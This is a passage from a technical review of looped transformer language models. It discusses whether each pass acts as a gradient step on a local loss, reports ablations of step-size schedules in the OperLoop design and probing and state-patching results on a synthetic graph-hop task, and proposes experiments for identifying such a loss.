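An ordinary loop fits this form if the target is the block's output, $t=\mathrm{Blocks}(o)$, and the objective is $-\langle o,t\rangle$, which falls as $o$ aligns with the target. With $t$ held fixed during differentiation, the gradient with respect to $o$ is $-t$. If $H=I$, $\eta=1$ and $\Lambda=I$, the decay deletes the old state and the gradient step writes $t$ in its place, which gives the ordinary loop, $Y_{\ell+1}=\mathrm{Blocks}(Y_\ell)$.

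Most existing loops have step size 1 in this form. Ouro, Huginn and Parcae have it because they replace the state with the block's output. HyperLoop keeps part of the old state, but Huang and colleagues account for this through a weaker decay, so its step size is also 1. One exception is RecurrentGPT, whose gate scales the output down as it keeps more of the old state.

The step size of 1 depends on how one writes the loop. Multiplying the objective and the decay by 10 and dividing the step size by 10 leaves every update unchanged. A different objective, $\tfrac12\|o-t\|^2$ with no decay and $\eta=1$, also gives the ordinary loop, $Y+(\mathrm{Blocks}(Y)-Y)$. So the same computation is a full gradient step on two different losses, and nothing in the trained model is evidence for one over the other. The target also changes with every pass, so the steps need not descend any single function.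 Huang and colleagues say that holding the target fixed is only a convention for the derivation, and that the local objective differs from the language-modelling loss.

A framework can suggest good designs even if it doesn't correctly describe existing models. Under this framework, the matrix that writes to the state should be the transpose of the one that reads from it. Imposing this constraint raised average accuracy on six commonsense tests from 59.14 to 59.29 for Parcae and from 58.93 to 59.47 for HyperLoop, though some individual scores fell.

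Their own design, OperLoop, uses the squared-error objective and sets the step size by

$$\eta_\ell=\sigma_\ell\,\eta_{\ell-1},\qquad \eta_{-1}=1,$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ is a learned function of the state with values between 0 and 1. If $\sigma_\ell$ were 0.5 in every pass, the three step sizes would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Training controls how fast the step size falls, but it cannot make the step size rise. The decrease is thus part of the architecture rather than something the model discovered, and Huang and colleagues report no learned values of $\eta_\ell$.

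They tested the design in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. The looped version runs four shared blocks three times between separate opening and closing blocks, and has 56% of the parameters of its 5-billion-parameter baseline. Each row below changes one part of OperLoop:

| Variant | WikiText perplexity | Lambada perplexity | Commonsense average | Generation average |
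|---|---|---|---|---|
| OperLoop, decreasing steps | 13.90 | 7.21 | 59.77 | 25.58 |
| Learned steps, free to rise or fall | 13.93 | 7.15 | 59.80 | 24.02 |
| Fixed step of 1 | 13.95 | 7.48 | 59.38 | 24.40 |
| Decreasing steps, inner-product objective | 13.92 | 7.25 | 59.36 | 24.84 |

Decreasing steps beat a fixed step on all four measures. The evidence for forcing the steps to decrease is weaker, because the unconstrained version is slightly better on Lambada and the commonsense tests. The case for the constraint rests mainly on the generation average, where the unconstrained version does worse than the fixed step. Each variant was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

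Huang and colleagues took the idea of decreasing step sizes from learning-rate schedules and suggested that a fluctuating step size could make the updates oscillate. Learning rates usually fall during training partly because the gradients come from random batches, but a loop over one fixed prompt has no such sampling noise. On a fixed quadratic loss, the order of scalar steps doesn't affect the final result, so any benefit of decreasing steps must come from something outside the regression theory.

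### A loop with steps that can be checked

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose correct intermediate results are known. The prompt lists the links of a cycle of 16 nodes in shuffled order, and the model has to name the node $H$ hops from a given start. Training supervises only the model's final outputs, not the intermediate nodes.

A four-layer block looped eight times solved the task in all five training runs, while a stack of 32 separate layers failed in all five. At a lower learning rate, the stack succeeded in four of five runs. The stack can therefore represent a solution, and it failed at the higher rate because training did not find one.

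To locate the intermediate nodes, Sesodia and colleagues trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to read each one from the hidden state. The probes found different speeds for an eight-hop question, depending on the number of passes:

| Looped model | Passes | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 16 | about one hop per pass in two of three runs, finished by pass 12 |
| 4 layers | 8 | roughly one hop per pass in all three runs |
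| 8 layers | 4 | several hops in a single pass |

The models with fewer passes also have more layers per pass, so the number of passes and the capacity of each pass change together. Even so, a pass does not correspond to a fixed amount of progress across models. In the successful stack of separate layers, the intermediate nodes mostly became readable only in the last few layers.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Sesodia and colleagues copied the state from a second prompt, with the same cycle but a different start, into the middle of the computation. In two of three runs of the eight-pass model, copying the state after the second pass was enough to make every answer match the second prompt. In the third run, the copy had to come after the sixth pass. This shows that the copied state determines the answer, but not that it contains only the current position.

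Copying the state from a donor prompt with a different cycle is a stricter test, because a model that continued from the donor's current node would then follow the original prompt's links. The model followed those links above chance in only one of five runs, and in at most 19% of cases. The copied state therefore probably contains more of the donor's route than just the current node.

A loop can therefore make steady progress without descending a loss. The node reached after four of eight hops is a necessary intermediate result, but it is no better an answer than the starting node. These models have at most 26 million parameters and were tested on only one synthetic task. Sesodia and colleagues also note that earlier work found little evidence of such a chain of intermediate results in Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters.

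### What would identify a loss

A looped language model's loop cannot descend the training loss on a new prompt, because that loss depends on a next token the model has not seen. Any loss it does descend has to be computable from the prompt alone, such as the squared error on worked examples in the prompt. An experimenter also has to specify this loss in advance, because, as the optimizer rewriting shows, one can always find some objective afterwards that fits a single update.

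One test does not require a candidate loss. If the update is $u(h)=-\eta A\nabla F(h)$ for some smooth loss $F$ and a fixed, symmetric preconditioner $A$ with positive eigenvalues, then the matrix of derivatives of $u$ has only real eigenvalues. Complex eigenvalues would therefore rule out every such $F$ and $A$, but not momentum or a preconditioner that rotates the gradient. With $A=I$, the matrix must also be symmetric. A causal language model cannot satisfy this for all tokens together, because later tokens depend on earlier ones but earlier tokens don't depend on later ones. At most, each token's update could be a gradient step on its own loss, with the earlier tokens held fixed.

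Passing that test would not identify the loss, so the next experiment would measure $\eta$ on a known loss. Suppose a looped language model receives regression examples whose inputs have different variances in different directions. A gradient step of 0.4 on their squared error would leave 80% of the error where $\lambda=0.5$, 60% where $\lambda=1$ and 20% where $\lambda=2$. An algorithm closer to Newton's method would remove a similar share in every direction. Within each pass, a single value of $\eta$ would have to fit all directions and carry over to new prompts. If it did, a change in the fitted value from pass to pass would be direct evidence of a schedule.

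Changing the loss halfway through the loop would test this causally. Some looped models add the encoded prompt again in every pass, so an experimenter could replace the examples between two passes without changing the hidden state. If the loop does gradient descent on the error on the examples, its next update should be a gradient step for the new examples, taken from the current state with the same $\eta$ as before.
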